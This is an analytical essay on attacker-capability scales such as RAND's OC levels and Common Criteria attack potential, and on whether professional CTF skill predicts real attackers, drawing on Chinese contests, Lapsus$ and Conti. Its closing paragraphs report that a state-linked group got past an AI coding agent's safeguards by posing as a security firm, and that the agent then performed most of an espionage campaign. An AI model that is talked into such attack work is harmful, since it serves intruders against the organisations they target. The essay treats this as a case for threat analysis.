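- reconstructing the weights from a model's answers

Five of these depend on people, buildings or physical equipment. Planting a flaw in a standard takes influence over the industry, which RAND thinks few organisations have other than some states and large technology companies. Only the last two look mainly technical. On this scale, a criminal gang would not become an OC4 attacker just by recruiting better hackers.

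The number of vectors that score above 1 rises from 10 for OC1 to 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest jump is from OC2, the lone professional, to OC3. Part of that jump comes from how RAND scored mixed categories, since each score represents whichever actor in the category is best at that attack. That may be a rich syndicate for bribery, but an employee with a key card for direct physical access to sensitive systems, where OC3 scores 3. A single OC3 attacker therefore doesn't necessarily have all 29 options.

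"Infeasible" is also a strong word for a score of 1, which allows up to a 20% chance of success. If ten attackers independently try an attack that has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. RAND warns that the risk from many attempts is higher than the score for one, but it still used a score above 1 as the threshold for including a defence against that attack in the matching security level.

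The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about spies, break-ins and tampering with suppliers, which matter most at the upper levels. When RAND asked what defences would be enough, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Disagreement this wide means the upper scores are rough guesses. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the people with the best evidence may have been unable to share it.

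### Operations are not actors

The definitions allow the same organisation to appear at several levels. An intelligence agency might send a batch of ordinary phishing emails at OC2, spend a year getting into a telephone company at OC4 and contribute to its government's most important operation at OC5. In its examples, RAND places experienced hackers under OC1 when they attack at random, and capable groups under OC2 when the target is a low priority. RAND also estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for a handful of operations.

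RAND did not always keep operations and attackers distinct. The levels' titles include "cybercrime syndicates" and "insider threats", a note under the scores refers to "a single arbitrary actor", and the conclusion mentions categories "of attackers". Later writers have mostly followed this looser usage. Irregular, Lahav's company, calls the levels "attacker operational capacities" on its web page about the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises RAND for defining the OC2 "actor" in numbers, though the definition it quotes begins with "Operations". It also fairly criticizes the phrase "likely thwart" for not giving a probability for "likely".

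*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the levels as a way to distinguish "adversary groups". It also collects descriptions of attackers from twelve developers' safety policies, including a 2025 Google DeepMind policy that refers to "RAND OC3 groups". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) bases the attacker in a risk scenario on OC3. This attacker is a crime syndicate of about ten people that breaks in through flaws in public-facing websites and devices, then deploys ransomware supplied by another group. The syndicate has about $1 million and its own attack infrastructure, and its members may specialise in tasks such as negotiation or laundering cryptocurrency.

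That study describes its syndicate as only "loosely based" on RAND's definition, and anyone modelling misuse does need to imagine a particular attacker. But its version of OC3 leaves out the insider, and so excludes any attack that depends on inside access. It also treats $1 million as the group's wealth, whereas RAND means the budget for one operation.

Suppose a ten-person gang has $1 million to spend over a year and carries out 50 attacks. On average, each attack gets $20,000 and about a week of the gang's time. The gang as a whole seems to fit OC3 well, but its typical attack is much closer to the OC2 limit of $10,000 than to the OC3 limit of $1 million. An analyst who assumed every attack had full OC3 resources would overestimate what the gang can do to each victim. But if the analyst saw only a routine attack, they might underestimate what the gang could do to a victim it especially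 cared about.

Labeling an attacker with an OC level is most misleading for states, because their operations vary most, and less so for hobbyists, who can run only one kind of operation. Calling an agency "an OC5 actor" suggests that it assigns 1,000 people to every target, when even the most capable states can do that only a few times.

Zhang instead proposes describing attackers by six separate attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An evaluator could then specify a brilliant attacker with no money, who does not fit well on either RAND's single scale or NIST's. RAND accepted this limitation to keep threats simple to compare, and advised readers to adjust their defences where an attacker differs from RAND's description.

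Some developers still use the levels for their original purpose. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links the protection of a model's weights to how dangerous the model's capabilities are. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that policy, the company now aims for "Security Level 2+" against misuse, which is RAND's SL2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. RAND put both threats in OC3, so Google DeepMind has in effect added a level between two of RAND's.

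### RAND's 2026 adaptation

RAND has since also applied the scale to the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) looks at how developers could protect them. It reprints the five definitions from 2024 unchanged, including the headcounts and budgets, and keeps the nine categories of attack. It also defines five new "insight security levels", one for each level of operational capacity.

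The list of attacks now has 44 vectors. Six are new and specific to know-how, including looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation and learning them from former employees. The other 38 also differ from the 2024 list. For example, seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants now have their own entries, while password cracking and access to zero-days at scale no longer do.

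The 2026 ratings also came from twenty new experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten working remotely. They judged whether each attack was feasible, yes or no, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score in 2026 therefore seems to mean that many experts thought an attack feasible, whereas in 2024 it meant that the attack had a high chance of success. The difference between the two sets of scores is therefore not a reliable measure of how much attackers have improved.

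The 2026 participants rated human intelligence threats, along with other risks from staff and poor procedures, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. In 2024, bribery, extortion and every other vector in the human intelligence category scored 1 for the two lowest levels, OC1 and OC2. The difference probably has more to do with the target than with the attackers. Weights are very large files that a company can lock away on a few servers, but an employee can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation at a conference.

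An OC level describes the capabilities an attacker brings to an operation, but the result also depends on what the attacker is trying to take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that their vectors are single techniques, while a real campaign would usually chain several together. Neither study scored how well operations at each level could chain techniques. RAND said in 2024 that its vector scores excluded the ability to combine attacks creatively, which affected the security levels only indirectly, through the experts' advice.

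## Where would a professional-level competition team fall on these scales?

Suppose five strong players reach the 48-hour final of a contest for professionals and solve most of its challenges. They have laptops and standard tools, but no attack infrastructure of their own. Calling an AI model's results "professional-level" in effect compares the model to a team like this one, so it helps to know where the team would fall on the attacker scales.

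### Placing the team on RAND's levels

RAND gives an OC2 operation "several weeks" and an OC3 operation "several months", so comparing effort requires assumptions. If people work 40 hours a week, one attacker working for four weeks (OC2) puts in 160 hours, and ten attackers working for six months (OC3) put in 10,400. The five players can put in at most 240 hours without sleeping, or 160 if each sleeps eight hours a night, which equals the OC2 figure.

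The gap between the team and OC3 is too large for these assumptions to matter much. Ten people working for three months instead of six would still have about 22 times the team's maximum of 240 hours. In a final with 20 challenges, the team also has to split those hours, averaging 12 per challenge, whereas an OC3 operation can spend all its time on one victim.

Comparing person-hours also overstates the team's ability, because adding people does not speed up every part of an attack. An OC2 attacker can wait two weeks for an employee to open an email, or for a software company to announce a flaw that the victim is slow to patch, while the team has only two days.

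| Attribute | The team in the final | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| People | Five | Between OC2 (one) and OC3 (ten) |
| Effort | At most 240 person-hours | OC2 |
| Calendar time | Two days | OC1 |
| Exploit skill | Strong, on prepared targets | OC2, possibly OC3 |
| Other security skills | Little evidence | No score |
| Budget | No evidence | No score |
| Infrastructure | The organisers' servers | No score |
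| Access to a victim | The organisers provide it | No score |
| Staying hidden | Nobody is looking for the team | No score |

OC2 is the closest single level, but the team doesn't match it well. RAND's experts thought OC2 operations were much more likely to succeed at social engineering than at finding and exploiting a zero-day. The final is fairly good evidence that the players have the skills behind zero-day exploits, but no evidence that they can trick an employee. They could therefore be much better than a typical OC2 attacker at zero-day exploits and much worse at social engineering.

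The blank row for access to the victim counts against the team less than the one for infrastructure. Outsiders at the first three levels also start without access, while attackers have some infrastructure of their own from OC2 upwards. The players might have some at home, but a contest result wouldn't show whether they do.

The team is similarly hard to place on the other attacker scales. The organisers know the flaws in the final but the players don't, so the team falls somewhere between the Defense Science Board's Tier II, for known flaws, and Tier III, for unknown ones. In STIX it falls between "advanced" and "expert" for the same reason. To place the team on NIST's capability scale, an assessor would have to guess its resources and opportunities.

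### Scoring the same team by attack potential

The Common Criteria standard combines skill with other attributes more explicitly. Its evaluators estimate how much an attack demands of the attacker, which they call its attack potential. The standard's evaluation methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), assigns points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
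| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

An evaluator adds the points and looks up the total. Attacks with 0–9 points require Basic attack potential, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High and 25 or more Beyond High. The bands determine whether a product passes. If its maker claims it resists attackers with High potential and an evaluator breaks it with a 21-point attack, the product fails.

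Expertise can add at most 8 points out of a possible 57, so it never takes an attack out of the Basic band on its own. The full 8 points require "multiple experts", a rating that applies only when separate steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Several proficient people still count as proficient. If the five players are all experts in web security, they earn 6 points for a web attack, the same as one expert would.

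The team also earns almost no points for anything else in the final. Forty-eight hours earns 1 point. The organisers hand out whatever information the players need, so knowledge of the target earns 0. The players can try as often as they like without risking detection, which fits the methodology's description of unlimited opportunity. Their equipment is standard.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Band |
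|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest challenge in one field | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | Basic |
| Contest challenge that needs experts in different fields | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 | Basic |
| The same, with specialised equipment | 1 | 8 | 4 | 13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Two months' work, with specialised equipment | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | Moderate |
| Two months' work, with bespoke equipment | 7 | 8 | 7 | 22 | High |
| More than six months' work by experts, standard equipment | 19 | 8 | 0 | 27 | Beyond High |
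| More than six months' work by a layman, standard equipment | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 | Moderate |

These totals all assume public knowledge and unlimited opportunity. The layman's attack in the last row scores far above anything the experts did in the final because an attack that takes more than six months requires a lot of patience, even if it needs no training. The points measure what an attack requires, so a team can't raise its total by working slowly on an easy target.

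An attack rated "Basic" can therefore still require experts. In an example from the Common Criteria methodology, a layman guesses a pass number in about 42 hours, slightly less than the length of the final. The methodology gives that attack a total of 1 and treats it as below Basic, although the Basic band in its own table starts at 0. The five-band result doesn't show the difference between that attack and the contest challenge, which scores 7 or 9 because it needs experts and which most people could not solve even in 42 days.

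The score for time also depends on how an evaluator treats teamwork. "Elapsed time" most naturally means calendar time, which gives the team 1 point. One expert working alone would need six 40-hour weeks to put in the team's 240 hours, which would score 7 points and bring the total to 13, or Enhanced-Basic. Under the methodology, attackers can partly substitute one factor for another in this way.

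Help from the organisers has a larger effect than this. Suppose they give players source code that a real company would show only to certain internal teams. Such knowledge counts as "sensitive" and is worth 7 points, so a 7-point contest challenge would become a 14-point attack, in the Moderate band, if the attacker had to obtain the code. An attack that needs at least a month of access to the target gets 10 points for opportunity, more than the maximum for expertise.

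Common Criteria calls the values a guide and says they are "not mathematically proven". The factors leave out motivation, even though the methodology describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. An expert with no wish to attack a product therefore gets the same points as one who is determined to break it. This matters when comparing contest players with criminals, because most players presumably have no wish to steal from anyone.

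The method also suits single products better than whole intrusions. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, notes in a comparison of rating methods that "multi-part attacks" are not really considered. The 2022 methodology warns that one vulnerability may make another easier to exploit, so a combination may deserve a lower rating than its parts, but it gives no formula for adjusting the rating.

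The point values may also change, which could move an attack into a different band even if the attackers stayed the same. Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists the 2022 methodology and requires evaluators to apply the latest corrections. The parallel international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), had a technical revision in May 2026.

### From the final to a real intrusion

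Suppose the same five players later decide to break into a company, steal its customer records and demand payment for them. The attack chain would include many steps that the final did not.

| Step | Do contests exercise it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | No | The organisers supply the targets |
| Studying the target | Partly | Players analyse a program, but do not have to map a company's systems |
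| Deceiving people | Rarely | There are usually no employees to trick |
| Finding a flaw and developing an exploit | Yes | Many challenges consist of this |
| Gaining access | Yes | The exploit often has to work on a live server |
| Gaining more rights and moving between machines | Sometimes | It depends on how the organisers build the challenge |
| Avoiding detection | Rarely | In a jeopardy contest, no defender is watching |
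| Keeping access | Rarely | A jeopardy challenge ends when the player gets the flag |
| Taking the data | Barely | A flag is a short string of text |
| Moving money | No | The players earn points |
| Running a team | Partly | Players divide up the work, but only for a weekend |

Choosing a target takes judgement, because the five would need a company that holds valuable records, has a weakness they can use and is likely to pay. A well-maintained website might offer them no way in.

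They might then do better to trick an employee into giving up a password. That takes a believable story and knowledge of how the company works, and the final would have given them no practice at either. Players who can reverse-engineer a compiled program may still be bad at writing a convincing email.

The players' contest experience would help less and less once they were inside the company's network. Irregular notes that the same flaw can make an easy or a hard challenge depending on its setting. Exploiting the flaw may be enough if the vulnerable program runs with full administrator rights, but if it runs under a restricted account, the player also has to escalate privileges. Contest organisers choose one setting for the players, while a company may have hundreds of machines with different settings, and many of those machines may be irrelevant to the records the team wants.

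The amount of data matters too. A player can copy a flag by hand, but a customer database may take hours to transfer, and a large transfer may set off an alarm. The AI model weights in RAND's case can take up terabytes, which makes their theft easier to notice. The team would have to move the data slowly or disguise the traffic, and keep its access until the transfer finished.

Attack-defence contests come closer to these conditions because each team faces live opponents, who may notice an attack and repair the flaw. Players therefore have some reason to hide their attacks and find another way in. But everyone in the contest knows that an attack is under way and when it will end, whereas a company's staff have no such warning, and an intruder who gives them no reason to look may stay for months.

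To collect the money, the players would also have to negotiate with the company, receive a payment that investigators could not easily trace, and turn it into money they could spend. They would have to trust each other afterwards, too. Dividing up challenges for two days shows that five people can cooperate under time pressure, but not that they can keep a secret for years or settle an argument over shares.

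*A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities* (2021) groups the work behind such operations into five pillars:

- researching vulnerabilities and developing exploits
- producing malware
- controlling compromised machines remotely
- managing operations
- providing training and support

A professional contest mainly tests the first. It may touch on the second when a challenge involves analysing malware, but that is different from writing malware that works reliably on a victim's computers.

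### Is exploit skill the part that matters?

Even so, one could argue that exploit skill should get most of the weight when matching contest results to attacker classes, because it is scarce and expensive, while the rest may be easier to learn or hire. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that attackers have struggled to assemble the expert-level capacity needed for sophisticated attacks at scale. If a lack of expertise is what limits them, a test of expertise measures the right thing.

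Exploit prices support this argument. RAND uses $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop an exploit for the Chrome browser. That is 50 times the maximum OC2 budget. If the five players could develop one themselves in their spare time, they would have something that most attackers with their resources could not afford.

Contests also test this skill fairly directly, and some challenges use real flaws. Irregular gives the example of Plaid CTF in 2014, where players used Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, to read the flag from a web server's memory. Someone who can only talk well about security would struggle to get a flag, so a contest result is better evidence of this skill than a CV or an interview.

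One reply is that attackers can buy capabilities they cannot build. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) describes a "grand cyber arms bazaar", where sophisticated capabilities are widely available from commercial, criminal and open sources. The 2021 primer also covers "access-as-a-service" companies, which sell ready-made ways into other people's systems. An attacker who buys from them could belong to a dangerous class without being able to solve any professional challenge.

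Attacks also get easier once someone has written the exploit. Common Criteria assumes that identifying an attack produces a step-by-step script for repeating it, and notes that freely distributed tools can reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Buying an exploit doesn't always remove the need for experts, though. In the smartcard rating method that GlobalPlatform describes, expertise can score up to 7 points for identifying an attack and up to 6 for carrying it out.

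Many attacks need no new exploit. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, and explain how incentives lead people to describe very ordinary events this way. For example, a company that has lost its customers' data has a reason to blame a skilled attacker instead of an old password. Attacks run by AI do not necessarily need new exploits either. In the AI-run operations that IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* examines, the attackers exploited existing gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

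Technical skill may also be a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports patterns among attackers who used AI that challenge the assumption that technical sophistication, or the number of techniques an attacker uses, indicates their risk. Anthropic's scheme for scoring such attackers counts sophistication alongside clear intent, intelligence about the attacker and efforts to avoid detection. The five players would score well on sophistication but, judging by the final, would get nothing for the other three.

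The reply is stronger for some attackers than for others. A criminal who attacks thousands of small companies can skip the well-defended ones, so exploit skill adds little. A spy who needs information from one particular ministry can't switch to an easier target, and may need a new exploit if the ministry patches its software and trains its staff. The spy then has to find or buy one. Contest results are therefore most informative about attackers who have a specific, well-defended target and cannot afford to buy access.

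That group may be changing quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. If exploits become easy to produce, the ability to solve professional challenges will set fewer attackers apart, and the steps that contests leave out will matter more. Sulmeyer lists two such steps that states have struggled with: predicting the effects of their operations and working around complex secrecy rules.

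### Three inferences from a contest result

People draw at least three different conclusions from contest results, and the evidence for each is different. The boldest is that success puts a team in an attacker class, so a team that solves professional challenges is an OC3 group or the equivalent of one. This would hold only if people outside the class failed, but thousands of teams enter contests, and those that succeed may consist of students, security staff or hobbyists who have never attacked anyone. The flags they capture would not distinguish them from a criminal gang in the same final.

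The inference from contest performance to attacker tier holds at the bottom of RAND's scale, since five strong players could easily mount an OC1 operation. At OC2 the contest evidence has gaps, and at OC3 it covers only part of what the definition requires. OC4 requires the infrastructure and legal cover of a state, so even a perfect contest score would add very little evidence that a team belongs there.

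Failing to solve professional challenges would rule someone out of a class of attackers only if every member of that class could solve them. OC3 includes insiders, and a disgruntled employee with a key card might not get one flag in 48 hours. The ransomware gang from the earlier comparison, which uses stolen passwords and known flaws, might not do much better.

The five players may also leave a challenge unsolved because they were asleep or because another was worth more points. Failure is stronger evidence that a team doesn't belong in an attacker class when the team has repeatedly tried suitable challenges with plenty of time, and when attackers in that class have to find their own vulnerabilities. A team that kept failing under those conditions would be unlikely to belong in the Defense Science Board's Tier IV, whose members discover new vulnerabilities themselves, but it could still be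 a successful criminal group.

Success in the final supports the more modest conclusion that a team has one ability some attacker classes need. The players have shown that they can find and exploit flaws in prepared targets under time pressure, and many of the same skills apply to real software. How much those skills matter depends on what else the people using them already have.

The ransomware gang has never found a zero-day, so recruiting the five players would give it the ability it lacked most. It already has a program to encrypt files, people to negotiate with victims and a way to collect payments. With the players' help, it might get into companies that patch every known flaw. A lone hobbyist who recruited the same players would gain just as much exploit skill, but would still have no infrastructure, no plan for getting paid and perhaps no idea whom to attack.

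Even the gang should not assume that its recruits will perform as well as they did in the final. A real target may have no usable flaw, so the recruits would have to decide for themselves when to stop looking.

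## What do known attackers show about competition skill?

The five players and the ransomware gang are hypothetical, but the histories of real attackers can test the same ideas. Some attackers did well in contests first, so their classes contain at least some people with competition skill. Others did serious damage without that skill, so their classes don't require it. Most of the evidence connecting contests with attacks comes from China, where government bodies sponsor many of the contests.

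### China's contest system

Cary and Benincasa (2024), in *Capture the (red) flag*, a study for the Atlantic Council, counted 129 different hacking contests in China since 2004. Of these, 54 recur every year. Among the recurring contests, 51 are CTFs, two are exploit contests (where players attack real products through zero-days), and one combines both. The sponsors include the Ministry of Education, the army, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency.

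The ten largest contests record more than 100,000 instances of participation a year. The number of people is lower, because Cary and Benincasa could not tell returning players from new ones and so counted them again each year. In their example, a team of ten replaces two members who graduate, so 12 people count as 20 over two years. Cary and Benincasa also estimated some figures, for instance by assuming four players per team where a source gave only the number of teams.

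Security agencies use some of these contests to find talent. An MSS bureau co-founded the Information Security Ironman Triathlon, and every team that reaches its semifinals now goes into a national database of cybersecurity talent. Cary and Benincasa could not establish who uses the database, and they think it may never have become operational. The Ministry of Public Security uses its Wangding Cup to pick candidates for a talent programme. But the same agencies also need defenders, and some recruitment is for private companies. The first Triathlon, for example, sent 90 students to a three-month training camp, after which a committee recommended students for jobs with members of an industry association.

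The Zhujian Cup, held on the last weekend of 2023, may have had its 200 students from 29 universities attack a real intelligence target. Participants had to fill in a political background form and promise to delete any data they took and any backdoors (hidden ways back in) they placed on the target. An ordinary CTF runs on a network built for the purpose, so there would be nothing to clean up. Cary and Benincasa also found no accounts of the contest by participants and no company supplying a simulated network, but they acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof that the target was real.

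If their suspicion is right, the students did the technical work for a state espionage operation, while the organisers chose the target and kept the data. The students would then have taken part without having most of the abilities that the attacker scales associate with such an operation.

Beijing Integrity Tech, which runs the simulated networks for at least 26 of the recurring contests, has a clearer link to attacks. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had seized a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, that the company had run in connection with Flax Typhoon, a state-linked hacking group. The botnet included more than 260,000 devices in June 2024. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025. Cary and Benincasa point out that a company in this position can store and study players' methods, though they do not know how much this helped Integrity Tech. This does not implicate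 the players, who may not have known about the company's other work.

### From a contest exploit to a spying operation

The best-documented path from a contest to an attack started at an exploit contest, where players look for flaws in real products such as the iPhone rather than flaws planted for them, as in a CTF. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), a study for ETH Zurich, follows Chinese players through both kinds of event. At Pwn2Own, a leading exploit contest in Canada, Chinese teams won 13% of the prize money in 2014 and 79% at their peak. In 2018 the Chinese government stopped the country's researchers from competing in such contests abroad, and China's own version, the Tianfu Cup, began that November.

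At the first Tianfu Cup, the researcher Zhao Qixun won $200,000 for breaking into an iPhone with a series of exploits called Chaos. Soon afterwards, attackers began using Chaos to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and didn't stop until Apple released a patch in January 2019. Benincasa takes this as a likely sign that the organisers share contest exploits with government agencies.

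He uses files leaked in 2024 from i-SOON, a company that hacks for the Chinese government, to reconstruct how flaws usually reach contractors. Security agencies collect the flaws that players submit to the Tianfu Cup and distribute them to their provincial branches, which pass them on to contractors. The state also gets flaws from technology companies, because a Chinese law in force since 2021 gives them two days to report any zero-days they find.

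The people who find a flaw may therefore never meet those who use it. Benincasa broadly divides Chinese hackers into elite researchers and contract hackers. The elite researchers win exploit contests and work for security companies, and there is usually no clear evidence that they take part in state operations. The contract hackers carry out those operations, and the ones exposed by leaks and indictments by mid-2024 had not entered contests. Benincasa suggests that contract hackers may be less skilled at attacking Apple, Google and Microsoft products, but he calls the evidence rather thin. Some may simply avoid contests because spies need to avoid publicity.

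This division of labour makes it hard to match a competition tier to an attacker class. Finding Chaos on a victim's phone would reveal more about Zhao's skill than about the spies'. His exploit was good enough for a state operation, but that does not make him a state attacker. The contest result shows only that he could build it, and there is no public evidence that he spied on anyone.

A few researchers also account for much of the best work. At Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, Yuki Chen submitted 68% of the flaws that one leading team reported to Microsoft. After Chen moved to a new company, Cyber Kunlun, in 2020, the old team's reports fell sharply, and Chen submitted 62% of the new company's. These reports measure research, not attacks, because Microsoft pays for them so that it can fix the flaws. But if a state's supply of zero-days depends on so few people, the number of entrants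 to its contests is a poor measure of its capability.

The evidence on ordinary CTFs, which resemble AI tests more closely, is less direct. i-SOON built a CTF platform to train its staff and held a contest to attract skilled people. It was also the main sponsor of a 2023 contest run by a team that had won at DEF CON. Benincasa considers this the closest known connection between a top DEF CON team and Chinese state espionage, but sponsoring the contest does not show that i-SOON recruited its organisers to hack anyone.

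*A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)* (Cary, 2024), the summary of a conference talk, states that APT40, a state-linked group, used CTFs at Hainan University to recruit hackers and obtain vulnerabilities for its operations. If so, the contests contributed directly to an APT's abilities, but it does not show what tier of challenge the recruits could solve.

Some Chinese hackers learned these skills without contests. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes how hacker groups in the 2000s gained experience from live operations, when China had few university courses and CTFs were rare. An investigator who looked only for contest records would have missed them.

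The government has since taken closer control of the Tianfu Cup. The Ministry of Public Security organised the contest when it returned in January 2026 after two years away, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reports that the prize pool had shrunk to about $140,000 from $1.9 million in 2021, and that new events tested AI agents that hunt for vulnerabilities. Results from those events will be weaker evidence of entrants' skill, since someone with a good agent may need less of it.

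### A contest player who attacked, and a recruiting claim

The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Cybersecurity Company Involved in Compromise of Firewall Products* (2024) accuses Guan Tianfeng, a security researcher at the Chinese company Sichuan Silence, of a large attack in April 2020. Unlike the contract hackers Benincasa described, Guan had competed in cybersecurity tournaments, representing his company. He had also posted newly discovered zero-day exploits online. Sichuan Silence works for Chinese intelligence agencies, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Hits Chinese Cyber Firm for Critical Infrastructure Attack* (2024).

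WorldECR's *US sanctions Chinese tech firm over critical infrastructure cyberattacks* (2024) reports that Guan allegedly used a previously unknown vulnerability to put malware on about 81,000 firewalls, devices that filter the traffic entering and leaving a network. Of these, 23,000 were in the United States. The malware was meant to steal data such as usernames and passwords, and the Treasury says Guan also tried to infect victims with ransomware.

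This is the best case for a link between competition skill and a dangerous attacker, because Guan had a contest record, had a working zero-day and worked for a state contractor. But the Treasury's account does not include the names of the tournaments or Guan's results, so it is evidence that Guan competed but not that Guan reached a professional tier. The zero-days Guan posted are better evidence of skill than the tournaments. Guan also had resources besides skill, since the Treasury says Sichuan Silence owned a device used in the attack.

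Even with this information, the attack is hard to classify. Finding a new vulnerability fits the Defense Science Board's Tier III or IV, but RAND lists untargeted attacks by capable groups under OC2, and an attack on 81,000 firewalls belonging to thousands of businesses looks largely untargeted. It could be espionage, given Guan's employer, or crime, given the ransomware. Guan's contest record would not have helped an analyst choose between these labels.

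In April 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, partly for hosting large conventions, alleging that two Russian intelligence services, the FSB and the GRU, use them as recruiting events. Vumetric's *Russian infosec firm Positive Technologies trying to stay positive after US sanctions* (2021) reports that some news outlets took this to mean Positive Hack Days, the company's flagship event. The company calls the accusation groundless, according to Channel Futures' *Positive Technologies Calls Out 'Groundless Accusations' of Supporting Russian Spies*.

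If the Treasury is right, Russian intelligence looks for staff where hackers gather, as many ordinary employers do. But the accusation concerns conventions, not contests, and a recruiter there may be as interested in a speaker who understands phone networks as in a CTF winner. The Treasury did not say how many people were recruited, so the case cannot show how often competition success leads to a job in Russian intelligence.

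### Serious harm with simpler methods

Lapsus$ was a loosely organised group that extorted large companies in 2021 and 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government's panel for investigating major incidents, examined the group's methods in *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board's later *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) described those methods as relatively non-complex. The group tricked employees and got around weak forms of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It often used its access to one company to get into another.

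One of its techniques was SIM swapping, in which an attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to the attacker's phone. Any login code sent by text message then goes to the attacker. This takes some persuasion or a corrupt employee, but no reverse engineering.

*Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (Joyce, 2023), a board member's account, counts some of the group's victims among the best-defended companies in the world. The board found that members of Lapsus$, some of them juveniles, had shown how easy it was to break in, according to Tech Newsday's *Ditch SMS-based MFA, urges board investigating Lapsus$ gang's successful attacks* (2023). The group sometimes seemed to want only attention.

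These attacks are strong evidence that a group can break into well-defended companies without professional-level exploits. They also fit RAND's scores, which gave even OC1 operations a 40–60% chance of making progress through social engineering against an average technology company. But the attacks do not show that the members lacked contest skill, because someone who could win a CTF has little reason to write an exploit when a phone call is enough. They also do not show how reliable the methods were, since other teenagers may have tried the same tricks and failed without anyone hearing about it.

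Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, was much more organised. In February 2022 it declared support for the Russian government as Russia invaded Ukraine, and someone later leaked its internal chats. Journalists and security researchers who studied the chats found a business with departments, managers and paydays. Programmers wrote the malware, testers checked whether antivirus products would catch it, and administrators looked after the servers. Reverse engineers studied other companies' software for weaknesses, while another team broke into victims' networks. Conti also had negotiators, and recruiters who advertised for staff on ordinary job sites.

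A good CTF player would have fitted in well with Conti's reverse engineers or the people who broke into networks. Most other jobs needed different skills, and many were routine. Ordinary staff typically earned about $1,000 to $2,000 a month. At the higher figure, RAND's example price of $500,000 for a Chrome exploit would have paid one person for almost 21 years. Conti could evidently run a large operation mainly with people whose skills cost far less than that. Salaries are an imperfect guide, though, because senior members and partners could also take a share of the ransoms.

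Ransomware groups can buy access to a network instead of breaking in themselves. Initial access brokers get into company networks, often with stolen passwords, and sell that access to other criminals. A broker may not need an exploit either if the password came from a list that someone else had stolen. Lapsus$ advertised publicly for employees who would sell their logins.

This kind of trade makes it unclear whose skill an analyst should measure. Suppose a broker buys a batch of stolen passwords, finds one that opens a hospital's network, and sells the access to a gang that rents its ransomware from a third group. The attack could close the hospital for weeks. The ransomware's author might do well in a professional contest, but the broker and the gang might not solve a single challenge. Analysts could reasonably put each of them in a different class.

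### A state-linked group with ordinary tools

State-linked attackers don't always use advanced methods either. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, which would be about one target in six if a handful means five.

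Claude worked on nearly every technical step. Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* lists the phases the operators gave it, which were reconnaissance, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, moving between machines, collecting passwords, and analysing and extracting data. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation on its own, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The operators got around its safety features by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

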